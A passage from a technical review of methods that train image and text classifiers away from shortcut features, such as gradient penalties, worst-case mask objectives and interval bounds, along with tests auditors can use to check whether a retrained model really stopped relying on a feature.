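On real X-rays, nobody knows how much weight a model should give each feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, generated data for which they knew the right weights. They tested four penalties on a model's weights: L1 (the sum of the absolute weights), L2 (the sum of their squares), EYE (a combination of the two), and causal effect regularization, which penalizes a weight more when its feature has a smaller estimated effect on the outcome. Their theory also covers a similar method, causal regularization.

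None of these is an input gradient penalty, but in a linear model a feature's weight is its input gradient, so an L2 penalty on the weight also penalizes the squared gradient. L1, L2 and EYE lack a mask, because they treat the shortcut like any other feature that the developer has not identified. Hong and colleagues gave the causal effect penalty something close to a mask by entering an effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made the penalty on the shortcut a thousand times heavier.

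The true outcome in their data is

$$Y = 4C_1 - \tfrac12 C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$$

The developer knows that features $C_1$ and $C_2$ are relevant, so the L1 and L2 penalties don't cover them. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are also relevant, but the developer doesn't know this, so the penalties cover them along with the shortcut $S$. In the test data, $S$ is random noise. Hong and colleagues measured reliance with an intervention test, in which they fed in 100 random values of $S$ and calculated how much the output varied.

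When $S$ was built from $C_1$ and $C_2$ alone, every penalty removed the model's reliance on $S$. This makes sense because the model can get the same information from $C_1$ and $C_2$, which are not penalized.

They then set $S = -\tfrac12 C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$, so $Y = 4C_1 + S$. The model can fit the training data perfectly with either the correct weights or the shortcut $S$. The correct weights of 1 and 2 on $U_1$ and $U_2$ add 3 to the L1 penalty. After the inputs are standardized, a single weight of about 2.29 on $S$ can replace them, so the L1 penalty is lower with the shortcut. The correct weights add $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ to the L2 penalty, but roughly halving them and giving $S$ about half of its 2.29 adds only 2.6. If the L2 penalty on $S$ is a thousand times heavier, the best solution gives $S$ only about a thousandth of its 2.29.

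The experiment matched this arithmetic. L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, L2 spread it between the shortcut and the other features, and only the causal effect penalty worked. The result was the same when $S$ was made by adding noise to the outcome itself.

In the experiment, L1, L2 and EYE increased reliance on the shortcut. The L2 result conflicts with a proof in the same paper that the penalty can't increase the shortcut's weight. The proof shows only that the weights shrink along certain combinations of features, and a single weight can still grow. For example, if a weight is the sum of two parts, 1 and −1, and the penalty halves only the second, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5.

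In another test, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified relevant feature. At a correlation of 0.41, the test error was 1.48 with L2, 0.24 with no penalty, and 0.0002 with the causal effect penalty. They also applied the penalties to the first layer of a small neural network, but these failed even when the shortcut was built only from $C_1$ and $C_2$. A first-layer weight is no longer the slope of the output, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output.

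The one penalty that worked was designed with knowledge of the shortcut. A gradient penalty with a correct mask has the same advantage, but in practice someone has to find the shortcut first and mask every feature that could replace it.

### Masks for a million photographs

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) provides more than a million masks for ordinary photographs, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To make them, the researchers used individual features inside a trained network as detectors and asked crowd workers whether each feature responded to the object itself or to its surroundings.

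They then trained ResNet-50 networks with a penalty on the gradient of the classification loss outside the object. A second method added random noise outside the object in about half of the training batches. To test reliance, they added noise either outside the object or on it and measured how many images the network still classified correctly.

| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
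|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

An ordinary network lost 22.4 points when the surroundings became noisy. A network trained with the gradient penalty lost 20.7, so it relied on the surroundings almost as much. The 1.7-point improvement may be chance, since scores under noise varied by about 2 points between the four runs. A network trained with both noise and the penalty lost only 11.1 points.

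Noise may have produced the better result by moving each image away from the original example, so that the penalty applies to slopes at many points around it. This makes it harder for the network to be flat at the examples and steep between them. The comparison favours noise, though, because training with it exposed the networks to the kind of image used in the test.

### Tags in the corners of X-rays

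Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, used shortcuts that a mask can cover completely. They added text tags to the corners of chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and of knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis. In training, the tags matched the diagnosis. At test time, they swapped the chest tags and reassigned the knee tags at random, so a network that ignored the tags would score the same as it did with matching tags.

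The extended version of the paper also reports the share of the tag's pixels whose input gradients were in the steepest quarter. The table gives results for the 2017 penalty with exact masks, averaged over five runs. The pneumonia score is the F-score (higher is better), and the knee score is the average error in grades (lower is better).

| Task and network | Tag pixels in steepest quarter, no penalty | Same, with penalty | Score, tags as in training | Score, tags changed | Network trained without tags, tags changed |
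|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, VGG-16 | 26% | 0% | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| Pneumonia, ResNet-18 | 8% | 2% | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
| Pneumonia, DenseNet-121 | 8% | 8% | 0.994 | 0.429 | 0.943 |
| Knee, VGG-16 | 66% | 2% | 0.275 | 1.167 | 0.490 |
| Knee, ResNet-18 | 35% | 22% | 0.819 | 1.224 | 0.602 |
| Knee, DenseNet-121 | 33% | 29% | 1.179 | 1.233 | 0.600 |

On the pneumonia X-rays, the penalty worked well for VGG-16 and fairly well for ResNet-18. Without it, changing the tags would have cut their scores to about 0.71.

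VGG-16 on the knee X-rays is the clearest case in this literature of a good-faith penalty that cleaned up the saliency map but left the model relying on the shortcut. The tag almost vanished from the largest gradients, but the average error more than quadrupled when the tags changed. On X-rays without tags, the error was 1.243, about the same as for networks in the study that had failed to train, so VGG-16 seems to have learned hardly anything except the tags.

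The pneumonia results for DenseNet-121 show that a gradient map can miss a feature the network relies on, even when the network is trained without a penalty. Only 8% of the tag's pixels were among the quarter of pixels with the largest gradients, fewer than the 25% expected by chance. Yet changing the tags cut that network's score from 0.994 to 0.426.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the deeper layers, where the tags can reappear even if the input gradients are small. For VGG-16 on the knee X-rays, every tag pixel fell within the most active quarter of the last layer they examined. On the pneumonia X-rays, where the penalty worked for the same network, only 5% of tag pixels did.

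Their own method, the targeted activation penalty, acts directly on those layers. A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the image, so the method can shrink the mask to the layer's size and penalize any activity inside it. With exact masks, this reduced the knee error with changed tags to between 0.59 and 0.62 on all three networks, close to the error of networks trained without tags. On MNIST with grey patches, it did slightly worse than the 2017 penalty (97.9% compared with 98.7%).

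The activation penalty also takes much less computation. The 2017 penalty made training three to five times slower, and for VGG-16 it raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. The activation penalty added almost nothing to either. For the 237-layer EfficientNet-B0, testing different penalty strengths took 50 hours of GPU time with the 2017 penalty and 4 with the activation penalty.

The activation penalty still depends on good masks. Zhang and colleagues also generated masks automatically, using a network trained on a small set of clean images. These masks worked well for pneumonia, but with them VGG-16 went back to relying on the tags in the knee X-rays.

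### Choosing the strength without a clean test set

Several of these failures may have occurred because the researchers didn't find the right penalty strength. For DenseNet-121 on the pneumonia X-rays, Zhang and colleagues chose a strength of 0.0000001, ten thousand times lower than for the other two networks, so the penalty probably had no effect. They had tuned it under favourable conditions, on validation images with changed tags.

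Viviano and colleagues also tested the more usual case, where the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. They used the pneumonia task and set every penalty to a strength of 1. Models from ordinary training, GradMask and the 2017 penalty all had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation images and 0.36 or 0.37 on the test images, so the validation score didn't help in choosing between the methods. The researchers recommend taking the validation data from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

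Tuning the penalty strength for overall accuracy can even increase a model's reliance on the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studied linear regression with an L2 penalty and found a range of strengths in which a stronger penalty lowered the test loss but raised the model's reliance on the shortcut.

Knowing the groups doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several correction methods, including RR-ClArC, which penalizes the slope of the output along a direction inside the network that represents the shortcut. RR-ClArC usually came second among these methods. But accuracy averaged over the groups in the validation data was often a poor guide to test performance. In one experiment with imperfect group labels, the selected network did worse than those from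 two competing methods, even though the search had also produced a network that would have done well.

### Better accuracy on new data

Other recent studies report clearer gains from training on saliency maps. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a network learned which regions matter for the task while it was being trained to align its saliency with them. After training on one collection of photographs, it classified 96.6% of another collection correctly, compared with 91.9% for the best alternative. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used maps of where people look and improved the detection of fake irises and computer-generated faces that differed from the training examples.

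These gains are useful whatever caused them, but neither result isolates one shortcut, so the gains could come from less overfitting generally. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which also improved both accuracy and overlap with human masks, warns against treating that overlap as proof that a model is robust or uses the right causes.

The evidence that the plain gradient penalty works is strongest when the shortcut sits in one place and the masks cover all of it, as with grey patches and the tags on chest X-rays. Under those conditions the penalty often greatly reduces reliance on the shortcut, though it failed on all three networks with the knee X-rays, which also met the conditions. It is unreliable when the shortcut is spread across the image, when unmasked features carry the same information, or when the developer has no data to set the penalty's strength.

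## Can the penalty be changed so that only a real change satisfies it?

The 2017 penalty penalizes slopes only at the training examples, so a model can be flat there and steep between them. Two newer training objectives address this by penalizing how the model responds as the masked features vary over a range. Heo, Piratla and colleagues penalize the worst prediction that any change inside the mask can cause. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) still penalize the gradient, but at the point near each example where it is largest.

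Both objectives can rule out a model that is flat only at the examples, if the range is wide enough and training can find the worst point in it. But neither stops a model from switching to a proxy feature outside the mask.

### The worst change inside the mask

For each training example $x_n$ with label $y_n$ and mask $m_n$, Heo, Piratla and colleagues minimize

$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big)$$

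Here $\ell$ is the usual loss. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only masked features change, each by at most the radius $\kappa$. The maximum selects the change that raises the loss most, and training then lowers the loss at that point.

Consider again the hospital tag, with $s = 1$ on an X-ray that has the tag and $s = -1$ on one that doesn't, and suppose that the sick patients in the training data are exactly the ones with tags. A model with the logit $f(s) = (3s - s^3)/2$ uses only the tag, yet its slope is zero on every X-ray. Within a distance $\kappa$ of $s = 1$, its logit falls as low as

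$$1 - \frac{3\kappa^2 + \kappa^3}{2}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ the lowest logit is 0.98 instead of 1, and the loss rises only from 0.313 to 0.317. With $\kappa = 1$ the lowest logit is $-1$ and the loss is 1.31. So the new objective penalizes this model, but the penalty is large only if the radius is large.

The two-neuron ReLU network from earlier outputs exactly 1 for every $s$ above $\tfrac12$, so with a radius $\kappa$ below $\tfrac12$, its worst-case loss on a tagged X-ray is no higher than its ordinary loss. Once $\kappa$ reaches 1, a model that uses only the tag can no longer fit the data, because $s = 0$ is within range of both kinds of X-ray and would need two different answers. But a model that also uses the lungs could still change its answer when someone switches the tag. To rule that out on the training X-rays, $\kappa$ has to be at least 2, the distance between the two values of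 $s$.

### Three ways to estimate the worst case

Finding the exact maximum in a neural network takes far too much computation, so Heo, Piratla and colleagues tried three approximations.

**Random sampling** adds noise to the masked features several times and averages the loss. Singla and colleagues had used noise in a similar way on Salient ImageNet. The average can be low even if a few of the noise samples greatly increase the loss.

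**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) searches for a damaging change by repeatedly moving the masked features a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moving them back into the allowed range whenever they leave it. The experiments used seven steps. The search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so it may underestimate the worst case.

**Interval bounds** overestimate it. This method passes a whole range of inputs through the network and computes, for every neuron, an interval guaranteed to contain all the values the neuron can take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If the inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, the outputs of a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie within $|W|r$ of $W\mu + b$. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, training computes the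 loss from the lower bound on the correct class's logit and the upper bound on every other class's logit.

We can work this out for the two-neuron network

$$f(s) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(s + \tfrac12) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - \tfrac12) - 1$$

at $s = 1$ with a radius of 0.25. The first neuron lies between 1.25 and 1.75, and the second between 0.25 and 0.75. Combining the extremes gives an output between 0 and 2. The true output is 1 throughout, because the two neurons rise and fall together and cancel. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between nodes.

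This looseness is useful. Interval bounds grow with the size of the weights even when the weights cancel, so training on the bounds would penalize the network at every radius, including those below $\tfrac12$, where the exact worst-case objective would not. However, training on the bounds would also penalize harmless cancellations.

### What the theory guarantees

In the Gaussian process setting of their Theorem 1, Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove a second result for training that covers a range of shortcut values. If $x_2$ is the shortcut, their Theorem 2 states that

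$$\left|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)\right| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

As before, $\alpha/\beta$ is small only for very smooth functions. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut coordinate, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The new quantity, $C$, is the largest distance along the shortcut coordinate from any input to the nearest covered input, where an input is covered if training has brought its loss below a small threshold.

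When the slopes are zero at the training points, only smoothness can keep the model from depending on the shortcut. Under Theorem 2, better coverage is another way to do this, because it lowers $C$ without making the whole function smoother. On two-dimensional toy data, training with interval bounds produced nearly vertical decision boundaries without weight decay.

But the theorem takes $C$ as given. How small $C$ gets depends on the radius and on how well training finds the worst case. Covered points can also differ slightly in output, because their loss is low but not zero.

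Coverage becomes harder when the mask contains many features. Proposition 1 in the same paper describes a linear regression with $D$ masked features, each of which equals the label exactly, and one core feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise of variance 1 on the masked features, the weights are

$$w_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

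With $K = 10$, the core feature gets a weight of 0.91 when there is one masked feature, but only 0.01 when there are 1,000. The added noise makes each masked feature unreliable, but it is independent across features, so the model can average all 1,000 and recover the label.

The proposition covers only random noise. An exact search for the worst case would shift all the masked features in the same direction. In this example, that would move the output by $\kappa D/(D+K)$, which is almost $\kappa$ when $D$ is large, so the model's reliance on those features would be obvious. Heo, Piratla and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that in deep networks the search gets harder as the mask grows.

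### A harder Decoy MNIST

They tested the methods on a version of Decoy MNIST in which the shortcut is a coloured area that fills half the image, beside the digit. The two halves swap places at random. The colour reveals the label in the training data, but in the validation and test images it is the colour of a different digit, chosen at random. Worst-group accuracy here is the accuracy on the digit that the network classifies worst. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the worst group.

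| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 10.5% ± 5.4 |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 19.5% ± 1.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% ± 1.1 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% ± 2.0 |
| PGD | 67.6% | 51.4% ± 0.3 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% ± 0.6 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% ± 0.4 |

The poor result for random noise fits Proposition 1, since every pixel in half of the image reveals the label.

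The most informative comparison is between the gradient penalty and interval bounds. On the training images, the median size of the masked gradient was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds, about 2,900 times larger. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 47.6% with interval bounds, a difference small enough to be explained by variation between runs. Choosing the network with the smaller masked gradient would therefore not have improved worst-group accuracy.

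One reason is that the gradient penalty also flattened the network's response to the digit. The masked gradient was 0.26 times as large as the gradient on the digit in the network trained with the gradient penalty, and 0.05 times as large in the network trained with interval bounds. Scale may also explain some of the difference, because multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the gradients by 1,000 without changing any answer. But even the ratio, which removes the effect of scale, differs fivefold between two networks that performed equally well.

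The 46.2% figure may be favourable to the gradient penalty, because the researchers also tuned weight decay for it. In a separate sweep over six penalty strengths, the penalty's worst-group accuracy never exceeded 36.2%.

Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds mostly solved the problem. Heo, Piratla and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppresses the many masked pixels at once, while the bounds preserve the response to the digit. The measured gradients are consistent with this explanation.

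### Leaves, skin lesions and photographs

The gains on real images were smaller. In a set of plant photographs, networks judged whether a leaf was diseased partly from the background. Heo, Piratla and colleagues tested them on images with the background replaced by a constant colour. Worst-group accuracy was 54.8% after ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 73.8% with interval bounds, and 80.1% with both. PGD alone reached 78.5%, and adding the gradient penalty to it did not help (76.7%).

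On the skin lesion photographs, where a coloured patch is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2% with the gradient penalty and 67.5% with PGD and the gradient penalty. An intervention test on the same data shows how much reliance remained. The researchers painted over the patches in benign images with an average colour and ran the networks again:

| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch removed |
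|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% | 62.2% ± 17.0 |
| Interval bounds | 98.5% | 81.6% ± 16.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6% | 82.5% ± 9.5 |

Even the best of these networks changed its answer on at least 17% of the images when the patch was removed. The results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain, but none of them eliminated reliance on the patch.

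PGD also works on larger networks. Heo, Piratla and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it further on six classes from Salient ImageNet. Noise in the irrelevant regions then lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the ordinary network, 6.1 points for the network with the gradient penalty, and 0.8 points for the network with both PGD and the gradient penalty.

### Penalizing the steepest slope nearby

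Ghitu and colleagues call their objective R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". It is

$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \left\lVert m_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + m_n \odot \xi)\right\rVert$$

Unlike the 2017 penalty, R4 measures the masked gradient at the nearby point where it is largest, considering only changes to masked features.

This gives a bound on reliance. Let $\delta$ be the largest masked gradient in the neighbourhood, and move from $x$ to $x + m \odot \xi$ in a straight line. Every point on the line lies in the neighbourhood, so at each of them the output changes at a rate of at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. Adding up the changes along the line gives

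$$\left|f(x + m \odot \xi) - f(x)\right| \;\le\; \delta\,\lVert m \odot \xi\rVert \;\le\; \delta\epsilon$$

In the tag example, if the radius is at least 2 and training brings $\delta$ down to 0.01, switching the tag on a training X-ray can change the output by at most 0.02.

Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$. Their derivation wrongly infers from a small gradient that the second derivative is also small. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of at most 10, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. Their bound still holds, because the direct argument above gives a tighter one. They also use the extra term to argue that the earlier objective overlooks curvature. But the worst output over a range already includes the effect of any curvature in that range, so if R4 works better in practice, the reason is probably how training approximates the two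 maxima.

For the cubic $f(s) = (3s - s^3)/2$, the steepest slope within $\epsilon$ of $s = 1$ is $\tfrac32(2\epsilon + \epsilon^2)$, which is 0.315 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 4.5 for $\epsilon = 1$. R4 therefore penalizes this model, which the 2017 penalty did not penalize. R4 still does not penalize the two-neuron network when $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac12$, because that network's slope is zero throughout the neighbourhood.

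The bound also applies only to the output whose gradient is penalized. If that output is a single logit, say the first, a model with logits $(0, -2s)$ has zero penalty at any radius, even though its probabilities depend on the tag. The objective of Heo, Piratla and colleagues avoids this by using the loss, which depends on the probabilities.

### Random, adversarial and certified versions

R4 also needs approximations. The random version samples points in the neighbourhood and takes the worst one. The adversarial version searches for the worst point by gradient steps. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear, so their slope is constant within each piece, and this search has a direction to follow only if it uses the gradient of a probability or of the loss. The certified version runs interval bounds forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation. This gives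 an interval for each masked feature that is guaranteed to contain the slope everywhere in the neighbourhood.

Ghitu and colleagues' formulas for these versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the example, rather than its size. For the cubic this makes no difference, since the slope at the example is zero. But a model with $f(s) = s$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the formulas taken literally would give it no penalty, even though it relies on the tag completely. Adding the 2017 penalty would fix this, because the size of the gradient at a nearby point can't exceed its size at the example plus the size of the change.

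The experiments used the original Decoy MNIST with a small patch in the corner, so the results aren't comparable with those on the harder version. Decoy IMDB is a set of film reviews. In training, every positive review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. A word can't change by a small amount, so for text the random and adversarial versions replace known shortcut words with other shortcut words. These are worst-group accuracies with standard deviations, in percent:

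| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy IMDB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 64.7 ± 19.7 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| Interval bounds | 83.7 ± 4.2 | not tested | 69.6 ± 11.7 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | not tested | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| R4, random | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 74.0 ± 5.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 83.0 ± 12.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
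| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | not tested | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, the certified version was clearly the best. On the film reviews, the adversarial version had the highest average, but the spread was wide. On the skin lesions, the certified version did about as well as the older combination of interval bounds and gradient penalty. Random sampling did best there, even though it is the crudest of the three approximations, so a closer estimate of the worst case doesn't seem to be the only thing that matters.

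Ghitu and colleagues also measured gradient fragility, their term for the average width of the certified interval around each masked slope. On Decoy MNIST, it fell from 497 after ordinary training to 4.4 with the gradient penalty and 0.93 with certified R4, which agrees with the accuracies. On the skin lesions, fragility did not match accuracy. The gradient penalty had the lowest fragility, 0.0017, while the random version had the best worst-group accuracy and a fragility of 1.4, more than 800 times higher. The researchers attribute this to the gradient penalty having made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch.

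Fragility is therefore another gradient measure on which a poor network can score very well. A model with $f(s) = s$ would score a perfect 0, because its slope never varies. Certified R4 also has an advantage on this measure, because it trains on the same kind of interval. A high value may come from loose bounds instead of a changing gradient.

### How wide should the range be?

The results depend on the radius, which has to be large enough to cover the values that the shortcut takes. On the harder Decoy MNIST, PGD with the gradient penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 30.0% at a radius of 0.1, 91.3% at 1, 95.8% at 3 and 86.3% at 5. Heo, Piratla and colleagues could choose a good radius because the colours in their validation images were misleading. Developers often don't have such images to guide their choice of radius or penalty strength.

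Large radii are also difficult for interval bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared methods that use these bounds to protect networks against small changes to the whole image. The best current methods still rely on interval bounds, and the resulting networks are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for shortcuts, since only the masked features vary, but those features may have to vary over their whole range.

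Developers can avoid choosing a radius by removing the masked region. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on an extra copy of each image that showed only the clothing, with an average colour in place of everything else. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label, about three times the best gain from their penalties on saliency maps. The method worked best for patches and backgrounds, and less well for a colour cast over the whole picture, which also tints the clothing. The training uses only one replacement for the masked region, so it doesn't guarantee how the network will respond to others.

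### Masks and model size

Ghitu and colleagues damaged the masks to see which errors matter. Enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask also covers core features. Moving them also did harm, but shrinking them had little effect on R4. That is surprising, since the uncovered part of a patch still reveals the label, and the paper doesn't explain why the networks didn't switch to it.

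Missing masks did less harm than bad ones. Certified R4 kept its accuracy on Decoy MNIST when most examples had no mask, and failed only when no examples had one. For the older methods and adversarial R4, the share of examples with masks made almost no difference as long as weight decay stayed the same. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay produced much of the robustness that earlier papers credited to the explanation penalty.

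Masks from a general segmentation program may not be good enough. *From Attribution to Action* compared masks from one such program, Segment Anything, with masks from a small network trained for the task. When the researchers added noise to everything outside the mask, all five classifiers they tested were more accurate with the small network's masks. In one example, Segment Anything had marked the surroundings instead of the dogs.

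Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so they are hard to use on large networks. Heo, Piratla and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than about four layers. Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for ResNet-18 or the language model BERT, and the accuracy of certified R4 dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers without retuning. PGD has no such limit, but it made training on the skin lesions 4.9 times slower than ordinary training, or 7 times slower together with the gradient penalty, compared with 2.2 times slower for interval bounds.

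### A copy outside the mask

Neither objective helps when a feature outside the mask carries the same information as a masked one. For example, the mask might cover only the gender column while the bank's model puts all its weight on the applicant's title. The model's worst-case loss then equals its ordinary loss, and its masked gradient is zero at every point, so it fully satisfies both objectives at any radius.

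Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely more on one shortcut when training removes another. They argue that this is a problem with how people find shortcuts and draw masks, not with the objective. For the bank, adding the title column to the mask would solve the problem, but someone would have to know that titles reveal gender and check for other columns that do the same.

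## Which tests separate a changed model from a changed saliency map?

If an auditor suspects a particular feature and has the network from both before and after retraining, two measurements on the same inputs show what the retraining did. Let $M_S(f)$ be the average share of a saliency map's total score that falls on feature $S$, and let $R_S(f)$ be the model's reliance on $S$. The auditor compares

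$$\Delta M_S = M_S(f_{\text{new}}) - M_S(f_{\text{old}}) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \Delta R_S = R_S(f_{\text{new}}) - R_S(f_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the feature's share of the map falls from 0.30 to 0.01. If the model's reliance on the feature also falls, from 0.15 to 0.01, the retraining corrected the model. If reliance stays at 0.15, the retraining changed only the map. If reliance falls to 0.10, two-thirds of it remains even though the feature has almost disappeared from the map.

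$R_S$ averages absolute changes, so it can miss a change of direction. If being recorded as a man added 0.15 to the probability of a high income in the old model and subtracts 0.15 in the new one, $\Delta R_S$ is zero even though the new model favours women. The auditor should also keep the signed change for each record.

A change in confidence can also distort the comparison. If a model's logit goes from $4s$ to $2s$, flipping $s$ from $-1$ to 1 changes the probability by 0.76 instead of 0.96, but every decision stays the same. Measuring reliance on the core feature in both models helps, because a general loss of confidence lowers that measurement too.

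### Four models and three tests

In the hospital tag example, let $s$ be 1 if the tag is present and $-1$ if not. Let $c$ be 1 if the lungs look diseased and $-1$ if they don't. Let $s'$ be a copy of $s$, such as a border that the same hospital's machine prints around every image. All three agree with the diagnosis in the training data. The model predicts that the patient is sick when its output is positive.

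The old model is $f = s$. After retraining with a penalty on the tag, the auditor might receive any of the models in this table, which all give the same output on every training X-ray.

| Model | Slope for the tag, at the X-rays | Output change, tag flipped | Output change, tag and border flipped | Tag's slope integrated from −1 to 1 | Tag's steepest slope from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
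| $f = s$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $f = c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f = (3s - s^3)/2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $f = s'$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last three models have a slope of zero for the tag on every X-ray, so a gradient map shows the tag as unimportant in all of them. Only $f = c$ is the correction the developer wanted. Flipping the tag or measuring the slope over its whole range exposes the cubic model, which still uses the tag. Neither test exposes $f = s'$, because that model doesn't use the tag. It uses the same information from the border, and the auditor finds this only by flipping the tag and the border together.

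### Changing the feature

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and compare the outputs. This measures $R_S$ without using a saliency method.

The result of a word-replacement test depends on what replaces the word. In a comparison of saliency methods for hate speech detection, Wang and colleagues measured unfairness by swapping the name of one social group for another, whereas the usual tests of saliency maps mask words. They found no clear link between how well a map did on the masking test and how well it detected bias. For example, a classifier might raise its score whenever a comment names any religion. Masking the word would then change the output, but swapping one religion for another would not, so an auditor looking for unequal treatment should swap names rather than mask them.

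The number of inputs also matters. If flipping the feature changes none of the predictions on 300 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would change fewer than 1% of predictions overall. The same result on 30 records would be consistent with a rate of nearly 10%.

When a test edits a feature out of an image, the network may react to the edit instead of to the missing feature. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided editing. In the 357 ImageNet classes where they had found misleading cues, such as water around an otter, they ranked the images by how strongly those cues appear. They measured reliance as the drop in accuracy from the images with the strongest cues to those with the weakest. All 89 models they tested did worse when the cues were weak.

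But the two sets of images can differ in other ways. In some classes, models did worse on the images with strong cues, and many of those images were mislabeled or contained several objects. So natural images don't isolate the feature. Edited images do, but they may not be realistic. If the retrained model relies on the feature as much as before on both kinds of image, neither problem is likely to explain the result.

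The auditor can also use worst-group accuracy to detect a proxy that nobody has listed, although the figure doesn't identify the proxy. On natural X-rays where the tag misleads, the border usually misleads too, since both come from the same hospital. When both mislead, the models $f = s$, $f = (3s - s^3)/2$ and $f = s'$ get every X-ray wrong, and $f = c$ gets them all right.

### Changing the proxies too

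To look for proxies, the auditor can train a small model to predict the suspected feature from all the others. In the example of the bank that discriminates by gender, this would pick out the applicant's title. The auditor then changes gender and title together and compares the outputs of the old and new models.

Testing each proxy separately isn't enough. Suppose an X-ray contains three copies of the hospital's identity and the model takes a majority vote,

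$$f = \text{sign}(s + s' + s'')$$

Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of three identical copies of a feature, each +1 or −1. Flipping one copy leaves the other two in the majority, so testing the copies one at a time would show no reliance on any of them. Flipping all three together changes the output by 2. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with removing pixels, where accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone.

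Changing proxies together can also produce more realistic inputs. A record that combines "female" with "Mr" is rare, and a model's output for it may be arbitrary. Switching both fields gives a record that could belong to a real applicant.

It is hard to decide which correlated features to change along with sex. In the Adult data, marital status and relationship reveal a lot about sex, but they may also predict income for other reasons. If the auditor changes everything that correlates with sex, the comparison is between a typical man and a typical woman, and a difference in output no longer shows that the model uses sex. It is better to report the results in stages, first changing sex alone, then adding near-copies, then weaker proxies. If the output changes only when the weaker proxies change, someone has to judge whether the model should be allowed to use them.

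### Measuring the slope over the whole range

The auditor can also integrate the slope over the values the feature takes. For the cubic model,

$$\int_{-1}^{1} \frac{3(1 - s^2)}{2}\,ds = 2$$

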